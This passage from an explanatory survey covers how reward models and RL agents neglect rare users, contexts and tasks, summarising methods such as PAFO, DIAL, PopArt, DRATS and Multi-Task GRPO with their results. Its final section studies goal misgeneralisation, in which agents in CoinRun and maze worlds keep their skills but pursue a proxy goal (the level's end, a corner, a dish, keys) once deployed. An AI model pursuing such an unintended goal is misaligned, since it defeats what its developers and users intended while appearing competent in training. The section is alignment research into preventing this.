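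The shared matrix restricts the models more when users far outnumber its columns, as in personalised reward models. *LoRe* (2025) learns a set of basic reward functions from many users and gives each user a weight for each function. For a new user, it fits only the weights, so a few judgements may be enough. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) similarly combines many shared parameters with a few for each person. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the idea to the updates that adapt each user's reward model.

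These methods can still fail a user with rare preferences. If nobody else in the training data cares about poetic style, the shared functions may not capture it, and then no choice of weights can express that preference. *LoRe* and SharedRep-RLHF also require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so a user who wants the opposite of what the shared functions reward needs a separate function for that, and the training data may contain too few such users to produce one. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates common from diverging preferences in such a model, which could help developers see what the shared part leaves out.

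### Merging specialists into one model

Zhao and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. Their method, PAFO, first trains a specialist for each group and then combines the specialists in one model:

1. Train a personalised reward model on all the data. Its input includes a learned code for the user and some of the user's earlier choices. This model serves as the majority's specialist.
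2. Continue training copies of it on the minority groups' pairs, to produce minority specialists.
3. Start the final model, called the *student*, from one of the minority specialists.
4. Train the student on everyone's pairs. For each pair, the specialist for that user's group supplies a margin, and the student learns to match it while also learning from the original label.

The third and fourth steps are a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs. If a specialist gives a pair a margin of 2, the student's target is a probability of σ(2), or 0.88. When the student's margin is 0, it predicts 0.50, so the push towards a larger margin has size 0.38. The push falls to 0.06 at a margin of 1.5 and to zero at 2, where the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would still give a push of 0.12. Distillation therefore reduces the influence of the majority's pairs once the student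 matches the majority's specialist, which gives the minority's pairs more relative influence.

Zhao and colleagues prove that these updates combine improvements for each group with non-negative weights, apart from an error term. The proof assumes that each specialist is at least as confident in the right answer as the student, which may not hold for a specialist with few training pairs.

The next table gives the full comparison on the two simulated datasets, with accuracies in per cent. VPL, GPO and P-RLHF are the personalised models described earlier.

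| Method | Personal-LLM, all | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, all | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 83.2 | 56.7 | 87.9 | 71.7 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 81.3 | 50.3 | 86.7 | 70.2 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 80.6 | 34.0 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 86.5 | 70.3 | 89.3 | 77.1 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Fairness penalty | 87.3 | 71.3 | 90.1 | 77.5 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
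| Reweighting | 87.6 | 73.3 | 90.1 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 88.7 | 75.0 | 91.1 | 78.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Reweighting accounts for only 3 points of the reweighted model's 41-point gain over the plain model for the DSP minority. Zhao and colleagues built the reweighted model on P-RLHF, which already receives information about the user and accounts for the other 38 points.

The comparison also tested only mild reweighting. Zhao and colleagues tried weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for minority pairs, then chose the one that best protected the majority while still improving fairness. If the minority makes up 15% of the pairs, a weight of 1.3 raises its share of the total weight to only 19%, and it would need a weight of 5.7 to have as much influence as the majority. Larger weights might have helped the minority more, but would probably have hurt the majority.

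PAFO improves on P-RLHF by nearly 5 points for the minority on both datasets, with no loss for the majority. Its lead over reweighting for the minority is less certain, because it is 1.7 points on both datasets, while sampling error alone is about 5 points on the 300 pairs in Personal-LLM and 2 points on the 1,500 in DSP. Its 2.3-point lead over reweighting for the DSP majority is more reliable because it was measured on 8,500 pairs.

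In one example from DSP, a user who preferred a literary style asked for three things needed in a job hunt. P-RLHF scored a rhyming answer 3.8 points below an academic one, while PAFO scored the rhyming answer 0.7 points above the academic one.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts separately:

| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
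| P-RLHF, trained on everyone | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| Student taught only by the majority's specialist | 71.3 | 90.3 | 69.6 | 78.9 |
| Fine-tuning instead of distillation | 73.7 | 89.5 | 67.4 | 77.8 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

The student has to learn from both specialists, since learning from the majority's specialist alone left results for the minority roughly unchanged. But merging the specialists into one model loses most of the minority specialist's improvement. PAFO kept 29% of it on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP.

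If the system knows which group a user belongs to, it can avoid this loss by using that group's specialist. On DSP, that would give 82.7% for the minority and 78.4% for the majority. Zhao and colleagues argue that group labels are often unavailable in use and that separate models need more storage and computation. PAFO doesn't need group labels in use, but it still needs the user's identity and history. In these experiments every test user also appeared in the training data, so a system could have looked up the group. The specialists could also take little storage, because Zhao and colleagues trained their models with LoRA, which adds a small set of parameters to a fixed language model. PAFO would be most valuable for new users, whom the experiments did not include.

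Distillation may also help when the contexts are domains, such as mathematics, code and safety. *RM-OPD* reports that distillation let one reward model handle all three with less interference than ordinary reinforcement learning on the mixture.

### Contexts without preference labels

A specialist is impossible if nobody has judged any pairs from the rare context. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a method for this case, called DIAL. It needs labelled pairs from a *source* context and unlabelled text from the *target* context. Training combines three tasks:

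1. A scoring layer learns to rank the source pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. A second small network learns to give source and target texts scores that are as different as possible. The difference estimates the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total movement needed to turn one set of representations into the other.
3. The language model beneath both learns to make this distance small while keeping the source pairs correctly ranked.

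If English and Korean answers have similar representations, a scoring layer trained on English should also work in Korean. The next table shows average results for four kinds of transfer, using the small language model Gemma 2B. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Source → target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
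| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal → informal online posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten safety examples → full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments → long essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

In the language test, DIAL matched a model trained on labels in the target language. The test was a favourable one, because the target texts were machine translations of the same kinds of Reddit posts and so differed in little except language. The gain might also be smaller with a stronger starting model, since the R3 models came within 3 points of their English accuracy without any such alignment. On essays, DIAL closed only a small part of the gap, and a simpler method that also trained the model to write the preferred source answers did slightly better (0.562).

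Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the target context is at most the error in the source context plus a multiple of the distance between the two sets of texts. But training reduces the distance between the model's representations of the texts, and two texts with similar representations can still require opposite judgements.

They give an example of how this can go wrong. In the source task, the model must pick the odd one out among several fruits and one vegetable, and in the target task, among several vegetables and one fruit. The model can match the source's fruits with the target's vegetables, as intended, but it can also match fruit with fruit and learn the rule "not fruit". That rule is always right in the source and always wrong in the target. Without labels from the target, training can't reveal the mistake.

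DIAL also depends on the contexts differing in ways that are visible in unlabelled text, such as language or document type. A minority of users may ask the same questions as everyone else and see the same answers but prefer different ones, and unlabelled text doesn't show those preferences.

### When sharing imposes the majority's view

Sharing a reward model is most useful when the rare context differs in surface form, such as its language, but not in what makes a response good. When preferences differ, a shared model applies the majority's preferences to the rare context if its input doesn't identify which group is asking or if it has no feature that represents the difference.

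How much data a context needs before it is better off alone depends on the size of that difference. Suppose sharing leaves an error b in the group's reward that no amount of data from other contexts would remove. A separate linear model has no such error, but its estimation error is roughly √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the group's number of pairs. Ignoring constant factors, the separate model becomes better when

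n > d / b²

With 1,000 features, that is 1,000 pairs if b is 1, 4,000 if b is 0.5, and 100,000 if b is 0.1. A group with strongly conflicting preferences therefore needs its own model after far fewer pairs than one with a slightly different emphasis. This would fit the mathematics results, where the groups had little in common and separate models began to outperform a shared one at a share of 15%.

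Developers rarely know b, but it helps to run the test suggested earlier for estimating excess loss, which trains a copy of the shared model further on the rare context's pairs. If the copy does much better on held-out pairs, it can serve as the specialist. If it does no better, the context may have too few pairs to justify one.

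## Do agents trained on many tasks neglect some of them?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning collects its own data by attempting tasks, whereas a reward model learns from a fixed set of judgements. The agent's policy and critic both learn from these attempts, so either could neglect a task. Most benchmarks give every task equal practice, so the task that falls behind is usually hard rather than rare. Only a few experiments deliberately make some tasks rare.

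### One critic for many reward scales

Suppose one critic serves two games, with typical returns of 1,000 points in the first and 10 in the second. The usual training step moves the critic's parameters in proportion to

(G − v(s)) ∇v(s)

where G is the return the agent collected and v(s) is the critic's forecast. If both forecasts are off by 10%, the error is 100 points in the first game and 1 point in the second, so the first game moves the shared parameters about 100 times as far. The policy's update contains the same difference between return and forecast, so the first game dominates the policy too.

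Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trace such imbalances to the size of the rewards, how often they arrive and how good the agent already is. An early lead on one task can reinforce itself, because as the agent improves, that task brings larger returns and therefore larger updates. Capping each reward evens out the sizes but not the frequencies. It also changes the goal, because if no reward is negative, the agent learns to collect many rewards rather than large ones.

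PopArt instead gives the critic a separate output for each task and keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of that task's returns. Each output n is trained to predict the standardised return (G − μ)/σ, where G is the return in points, so the forecast in points is σn + μ. As the agent improves, μ and σ change, and PopArt adjusts the last layer to keep this from shifting the forecasts. If μ rises from 50 to 80 and σ from 10 to 20, an output of 1 becomes −1, and the forecast stays at 60 points.

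The table compares the same agent with and without PopArt. A score of 100% matches a human player.

| Benchmark | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, capped rewards (median) | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| 57 Atari games, original rewards (median) | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| 30 three-dimensional tasks, test version (mean) | 58.4% | 72.8% |

The median of 0.3% shows that large rewards can badly distort a shared agent. But a median doesn't show how the agent performs on its worst games, and rescaling doesn't correct for rarity. A task that supplies 2% of the experience still supplies about 2% of the updates after PopArt standardises its returns.

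A related problem can arise when an algorithm standardises advantages across all tasks together. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) explain in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* that a task with low returns can then appear to have only negative advantages, so training suppresses even its good actions. Their agents learned faster when the algorithm standardised advantages separately for each task.

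These experiments measure how well an agent performs, not how accurate its critic is. The critic's error can be a poor guide to neglect. Corrado and colleagues tested a rule that gives more practice to tasks with larger critic errors. On 50 robot tasks, it did no better than equal practice because the errors tended to be largest on the easier tasks. Errors were probably smaller on harder tasks because an agent that always fails gets about the same return each time, which is easy to predict. The comparison did not vary how common each task was, so it doesn't test whether a critic's predictions are worse on rare tasks.

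### When tasks are rare by design

Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in simulated worlds where the frequency of an object, map or task is proportional to 1/rank^α. In Gridworld, the agent must find a given object on one of 20 maps. For the maps, α is 2, so the most common one appears in 63% of episodes and the four rarest together in 0.7%. In the Playroom, the agent must lift one of three objects in front of it or put it in a box. The objects are drawn from a set of 50.

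The table shows the success rates of IMPALA, a standard agent design.

| Test | Training frequencies | All cases equally | Rarest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | 97% or more | 65% | 59% |
| Playroom, putting | 97% or more | 62% | 49% |
| Gridworld | 85% | 69% | 24% |

The lifting agent succeeds almost every time on its own training mixture, but only 59% of the time with the ten rarest objects. Picking one of the three available objects at random would succeed 33% of the time. Nothing suggests that the rare objects are harder to recognise or lift, so their rarity most likely explains the lower success rate.

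A third world, the Labyrinth, has 30 tasks of varying difficulty, so Chan and colleagues trained agents with the tasks in one order of frequency and then in the reverse order. The average score weighted by training frequency was 0.55 with the first order and 0.45 with the reverse (1 is human level), while the unweighted average was 0.31 in both. The common tasks did better in both orders, which difficulty alone would not normally produce. But the six rarest tasks scored 0.32 and 0.35, no worse than the unweighted average, so the advantage seems limited to the few most common tasks. Scores also varied greatly between tasks.

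Reinforcement learning itself does not seem to cause the neglect. On a simpler task of finding a named object, the agent succeeded with 66% of rare objects, and an ordinary classifier trained on the same choice got 64% right. The classifier learns from labelled examples, as a reward model does.

None of the remedies that Chan and colleagues tried closed the gap. Prioritised replay, which trains more often on stored experiences where the critic's prediction was most wrong, raised success at placing rare objects from 36% to 44%, but it helped about as much with objects in general. Training the agent to reconstruct what it saw and read raised success at placing rare objects from 49% to 58%. A transformer memory raised the Gridworld average from 69% to 82% but left the rarest cases at 22%. Each result is the median of only three runs. *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in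 Long-Tailed RL Environments* (2025) uses the Gridworld, the Labyrinth and a new three-dimensional world to test an agent with a memory of past episodes.

In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of experiment on language models that is missing for reward models. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 4,000 prompts using GRPO, with a program checking the answers, and varied only the share of prompts from each of four domains. Either all four had 25%, or one had 75% and the others had about 8% each. The next table gives accuracy on five tests, two of them in mathematics. The 8% column averages the three mixtures in which the test's domain was rare.

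| Test | 8% share | 25% share | 75% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 88.7% | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.1% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 23.1% | 23.8% | 24.4% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.0% | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 46.2% | 47.4% | 48.3% |

In all 15 comparisons, accuracy on a domain was lower when the domain made up 8% of the training prompts than when it made up 25%. The difference ranged from 0.2 to 2.7 points and averaged 1.1. Rarity had a consistent but small effect here, perhaps because 8% is still more than 300 prompts and the model had learned much about each domain before this training.

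Zhou and colleagues then multiplied the rewards in each domain by a weight based on its share p. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, because that would cancel the weight. The mildest weight, log(1 + 1/p), counts a reward in an 8% domain about three times as much as one in a 75% domain, compared with nine times for the inverse share, 1/p. The mildest weight had a higher average than the inverse share on all three models they compared.

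With the log weights, the 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 47.8% over the four uneven mixtures, compared with 46.2% for plain GRPO. Even on balanced data, plain GRPO reached only 46.7%, so correcting for rarity probably explains only part of the gain. The method also gives extra weight to prompts the model often gets wrong.

### Practising the task furthest from its target

When every task gets equal practice, easy tasks keep using up attempts after the agent has mastered them, and hard tasks get too few. Corrado and colleagues' method, DRATS, shifts practice towards the tasks on which the agent is furthest from a target return. If J_i is the agent's average return on task i, the gap to the target is

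g_i = max(target_i − J_i, 0)

The aim is to make the largest gap as small as possible, which is the group DRO objective with gaps in place of losses. Taken literally, this would mean practising only the worst task. Training would then jump between tasks, and the agent would have no recent attempts from which to estimate the other gaps. DRATS therefore adds a penalty for departing from equal practice. With k tasks and practice shares q_i, it chooses the shares that maximise

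Σ q_i g_i − (1/η) Σ q_i log(k q_i)

The second sum is zero when every share is 1/k and grows as the shares become uneven. Setting the derivative to zero, with the shares required to add up to 1, makes log q_i equal to η g_i plus a constant. The shares are therefore

q_i = e^(η g_i) / [e^(η g₁) + … + e^(η g_k)]

This function is called the softmax. With gaps of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, the three shares are 9%, 21% and 70% when η is 3, and 0.4%, 4% and 96% when η is 8. DRATS moves only part of the way towards these shares after each round, and in the main experiments every task always gets at least a quarter of an equal share.

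Ideally, the target is the best achievable return, which makes the gap the agent's regret. That return isn't known in advance, so DRATS normally uses the highest return observed so far. An agent whose returns stay low would then seem to have reached its target, so on the robot tasks the target starts at the theoretical maximum of 5,000 points. It switches to the highest observed return once the agent succeeds more than half the time. DRATS divides each gap by the difference between the target and a random policy's return to put all tasks on the same scale.

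Corrado and colleagues tested DRATS on MetaWorld MT10 and MT50, sets of 10 and 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. DRATS had the highest average return on both, and their charts show that the improvement came from the tasks with the lowest returns. On MT10, the main differences were in picking up and placing an object, pushing one, and inserting a peg. After 6 million steps, DRATS had higher returns on these tasks than equal practice had at the end of training. On MT50, it gave hard tasks such as disassembly two to three times as much practice as the other methods did, and achieved much higher returns on them.

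In a third benchmark, six simulated bodies learn to move. DRATS was the only method to solve both of the hardest, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. It spent 40–70% of the first 50 million steps on the ant, while the other methods spent at most about 30% on the ant and made no progress.

Some other rules failed in ways that help explain this result. One favoured tasks on which returns were changing fastest, so it gave the humanoid task little practice because the agent was learning it slowly. Another had the agent practise the hardest unsolved tasks and drop each one once it was solved. The agent then forgot the dropped task and had to relearn it. Giving every task a minimum share of practice helps prevent this.

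In a small navigation test, DRATS learned fastest whether the four tasks shared a network or each had its own. Separate networks can't interfere with one another, so the way practice is divided among tasks must itself be a cause of slow learning.

The same test compared changing how much the agent practiced each task with changing each task's weight. When Corrado and colleagues kept practice equal and multiplied each task's returns by its DRATS share, the agent learned more slowly than with no adjustment. Hard tasks need more attempts to estimate the direction of improvement, and increasing a task's weight amplifies a poor estimate without making it more accurate. For equally accurate estimates, the four tasks needed data in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4.

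DRATS assigns practice based on how far the agent is from the target on each task, so a rare task gets more practice only if the agent does badly on it. The method requires a simulator that can start any task on demand. It also can't distinguish a hard task from an impossible one. If one of the ten MT10 tasks were impossible and the agent mastered the other nine, the impossible task would end up with about 78% of the practice, limited only by the minimum share for the others. Group DRO has the same weakness with randomly labelled data.

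### Why extra weight may change nothing

Language models trained with GRPO have a further problem, because a prompt produces no gradient when all the responses to it fail or all succeed. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation. If every reward is the same, every advantage is zero, so giving the prompt a larger weight doesn't help.

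Hard tasks produce many such prompts. If each response succeeds with probability p, then n responses include both successes and failures with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight responses per prompt, a prompt has a 99% chance of being useful when the success rate p is 50%, and a 15% chance when p is 2%. If two tasks with these success rates each supply half of the prompts, the easier one provides almost seven times as many useful prompts.

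DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards prompts that give no gradient and draws replacements. This avoids wasted updates, but the replacements that survive come mostly from tasks with mixed results. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how far this can distort a mixture of three tasks: Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic), Zebra logic puzzles, and a text version of ARC (inferring a rule from three examples). In one run that adapted only the task weights, ARC had a weight of about 0.80 but supplied about 45% of the prompts that gave a gradient.

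The missing gradients also make it harder to decide which task needs more training. The GRPO objective can be zero both when a model fails every prompt and when it solves every prompt, so an algorithm that sets task weights by loss may treat the two cases the same. Ramesh and colleagues therefore use each task's average reward instead.

### How weights collapse onto one task, and two repairs

Using rewards to find the worst task can also leave the other tasks with little weight in training. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the pure worst-task objective, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was worst, and the weight shifted only when another task fell behind. The Countdown task had almost no weight after the early steps, and both worst-task and average accuracy were low.

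Their method, Multi-Task GRPO, also takes account of whether a task is improving. After each step, it calculates for task k

s_k = I_k + λJ_k

where J_k is the average reward, I_k is the change in the task's GRPO objective, and λ sets the balance between them. A task's weight rises if s_k is below the weighted average for all tasks. Suppose λ is 0.2 and two tasks both have a reward of 0.3. If one improves by 0.1 and the other doesn't improve at all, their signals are 0.16 and 0.06, so the stalled task gains weight relative to the improving one. A large λ brings back the focus on the worst task, while a small one favours even progress.

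A *ratio-preserving sampler* then makes the useful prompts match the weights:

1. It uses the weights to decide how many useful prompts the batch needs from each task.
2. It generates more prompts than necessary, especially for tasks that often give no gradient. If 75% of a task's prompts are usually useless, it generates four times as many.
3. It discards the useless prompts and draws more for any task that is still short, up to a fixed number of rounds.

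The next table shows what each part of the method contributed when Ramesh and colleagues trained on the three tasks. The full method did not reduce average accuracy, though their text doesn't give the exact final figure.

| Method | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| Adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Ratio-preserving sampler only | 54.6% | 68.9% |
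| Full method (λ = 0.25) | 58.8% | – |

The full method beat GRPO by 28 points on the worst task, but DAPO alone achieved 22 of those points. Most of the gain therefore comes from DAPO's changes, including replacing useless prompts, rather than from choosing which tasks to emphasize. Without the sampler, adaptive weights helped the worst task but lowered the average by 8 points. After 80 hours of training, the full method with λ = 0.2 had an average accuracy of 60.6%, compared with 59.4% for DAPO, and a worst-task accuracy of 53.6%, compared with 43.2%.

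In a second experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained on easy, medium and hard versions of the same tasks. With λ = 1.2, accuracy on the worst task was 46.3%, 16 points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, but average accuracy was lower than with smaller values of λ. When they trained on one kind of task after another, accuracy on the worst task was at most 41.1%, and the model forgot some of what it had learned earlier.

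Each of these tasks had only 200 test problems, so a single accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 6-point lead over DAPO would not be convincing from one experiment, but the method led in every experiment. Its largest lead was with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, ARC and science questions, where worst-task accuracy was 37.6% with λ = 0.2, against 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for GRPO.

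A penalty that pulls the weights towards equality can also prevent collapse. When Ramesh and colleagues tried it on three tasks, it matched the full method's worst-task accuracy and had a higher average, though it did less well on ARC. On nine tasks it did worse, and a strong penalty lowered worst-task accuracy below DAPO's. A weakness of the improvement signal is that both of its parts give more weight to an impossible task, whose reward is low and never improves.

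All the tasks in these experiments have answers that a program can check, and Ramesh and colleagues leave open how the method would work without them. A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so fewer prompts would have zero advantages, but GRPO would then magnify tiny and possibly meaningless differences between scores. Comparing average rewards between tasks would also be unreliable, because reward models tend to score less common languages higher.

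### Groups that change as the model learns

Multi-Task GRPO uses tasks that are fixed in advance, but *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* groups mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them. For each problem, the method records whether at least one of eight responses was correct (pass@8) and averages this over recent attempts. Problems with an average below 10% form one group, those from 10% to 20% the next, and so on. A problem changes group only if its average crosses the boundary by a set margin, so that chance results don't move it back and forth.

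The method then gives more weight to groups with a high mean loss, which it tracks with a running average. Using total loss instead would create a *frequency bias* towards large groups. For example, 900 easy problems with a mean loss of 0.1 have a total loss of 90, while 20 hard problems with a mean loss of 0.8 have a total of only 16. The method can also adjust for a group's share of the batch. It multiplies each problem's advantages by e^(ηS), up to a limit, where S is the running average for the problem's group.

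But this weight can't help a problem the model always fails, because that problem's advantages are zero. The loss also comes from the GRPO objective, which Ramesh and colleagues consider unreliable for comparing tasks. Early in training, the weights favoured groups with higher success rates than the typical problem. The method therefore seems to concentrate on problems the model is beginning to solve rather than on its worst failures.

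A second version leaves the weights unchanged and varies the number of responses per problem, keeping the average at four. In theory, the noise is lowest when each group's number of responses per problem is proportional to the square root of its gradient variance. Extra responses also make a mix of successes and failures more likely. For a problem with a 2% success rate, the chance of a useful gradient rises from 8% with four responses to 22% with twelve.

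The table gives pass@8 for three sizes of Qwen3, with the relative gain over GRPO in brackets.

| Parameters | GRPO | Adaptive weights | Adaptive number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% (+9.7%) | 56.1% (+10.6%) |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% (+13.1%) | 62.3% (+10.6%) |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% (+9.0%) | 67.8% (+9.2%) |

The average relative gains of 10.6% and 10.1% correspond to about 6 percentage points each. These figures may be somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of each run.

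The main comparison gives no worst-group results. They would be hard to interpret anyway, because the lowest group is defined as the problems that the model nearly always fails. Worst-group accuracy appears only in a small side study of the first version on the MATH benchmark. The 39.6% mentioned earlier comes from that study, in which group DRO with fixed classes of problems reached 37.7%, so the changing groups and the correction for frequency bias together added about 2 points.

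## Can rare situations decide which goal an agent learns?

An agent that neglects a rare task usually performs only that task badly. But if the intended goal and another goal earn different rewards only in rare situations, neglecting those situations can lead the agent to learn the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse in a simulated maze is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly every training maze. Going to the cheese and going to the corner then earn almost the same reward, differing only in the few mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. A mouse that learns to go to the corner will do well in training but ignore the cheese when it is anywhere else.

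In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can happen even if the reward is correct in every training situation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders about, and argue that it may be more dangerous because a capable agent can do more harm.

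### Coins at the end of the level

The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, and larger shares increased that likelihood further.

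The critic had learned the wrong goal too. Its forecasts were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But the critic's mistake differed slightly from the policy's. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's forecast was highest just before the wall, yet the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. So correcting the critic might not correct the policy.

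The variety of the rare examples may matter as well as their number. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in new levels. In a maze, however, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept relying on location unless the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

### When average training permits the wrong goal

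Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned these examples into a general theory. They call each version of the environment, such as one maze layout, a *level*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, because a mouse could go to the corner and stay there.

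Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share when the agent is in use. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Their first theorem is about training on the average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, that policy can be optimal for the wrong goal and, in use, fall more than βC short of the best true return.

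As in the earlier arithmetic for rare contexts, a policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average in training, because it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, training could therefore stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. If every level in deployment is distinguishing and C is 0.8, that policy can lose more than 0.8 of a possible 1. The theorem holds whichever goal is easier to learn.

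### Why worst-case regret rules it out

The second theorem replaces the average with *minimax regret*. Training now looks for the policy π with the smallest worst-case regret, which solves

min over π of max over Λ of [V\*(Λ) − V(π, Λ)]

where Λ is any mixture of levels, V(π, Λ) is the policy's average return on it, and V\*(Λ) is the best average return that any policy could achieve. An *adversary*, which is an algorithm that selects training levels, carries out the inner maximisation.

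A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. According to the theorem, any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, so its true return in use is within ε of the best possible. A corner-seeking mouse can't satisfy this condition, because the adversary can choose a maze in which the mouse's regret exceeds 0.8. How rarely that maze appears in the original training mixture makes no difference, so the guarantee doesn't depend on α.

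The adversary needs to maximise regret rather than minimise return because some mazes are unsolvable. When walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy gets a return of zero, so regret is also zero, just as a group with coin-flip labels has zero excess loss. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that looked for low returns, unsolvable mazes usually made up about 80% of its selection, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes, which have the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

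The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose two levels look identical, but in one, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, while in the other the rewards are swapped. The agent can do no better than guess, so its worst-case regret can't fall below 0.5. It then has no incentive to reduce its regret below 0.5 in other levels, even where it can see exactly what to do. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) found that training can stall because the adversary keeps choosing levels in which the agent can't improve further. The paper's refined objective lets the agent continue learning in the other levels.

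An agent with low regret can also be unsafe. An expected shortfall of 0.02 could come from an agent that is always slightly slow or from one that loses everything once in 50 attempts. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more generally that comparisons with the best achievable return can't separate disappointing outcomes from catastrophic ones. They propose comparing an agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it.

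### Three maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three simulated worlds, varying α from 0.001% to 10% and measuring the agents' returns in distinguishing levels. Ordinary training drew levels at random from the fixed mixture. The last column shows roughly how large α had to be for this training to produce the right goal.

| World | True goal | Wrong goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
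|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish in different places | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they skillfully pursued the wrong goal, such as reaching the corner or the dish, or gathering keys.

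The regret-based methods came from *unsupervised environment design*, in which an adversary keeps adapting the training levels to the agent's current weaknesses. The simpler method, PLR⊥, samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimates and trains the agent on those. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the altered copies if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments these changes never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make variants of distinguishing levels but could not turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

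In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal at α = 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL did best when it used the exact regret, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate because the mazes were small. This version was robust in all three worlds at every positive share they tested. At the lowest share, ordinary training in the two cheese worlds would include only about 16 distinguishing mazes among some 1.6 million.

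Longer ordinary training helped a little, as the first theorem would predict if extra steps reduce ε. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.1%, the agent gradually switched to the right goal after 200 million steps. With smaller values of α, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold, since it would have been too small a share in two of the three mazes. An even smaller share might have been enough in CoinRun, because Langosco and colleagues tested no shares between 0% and 2%.

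### Why the threshold varies

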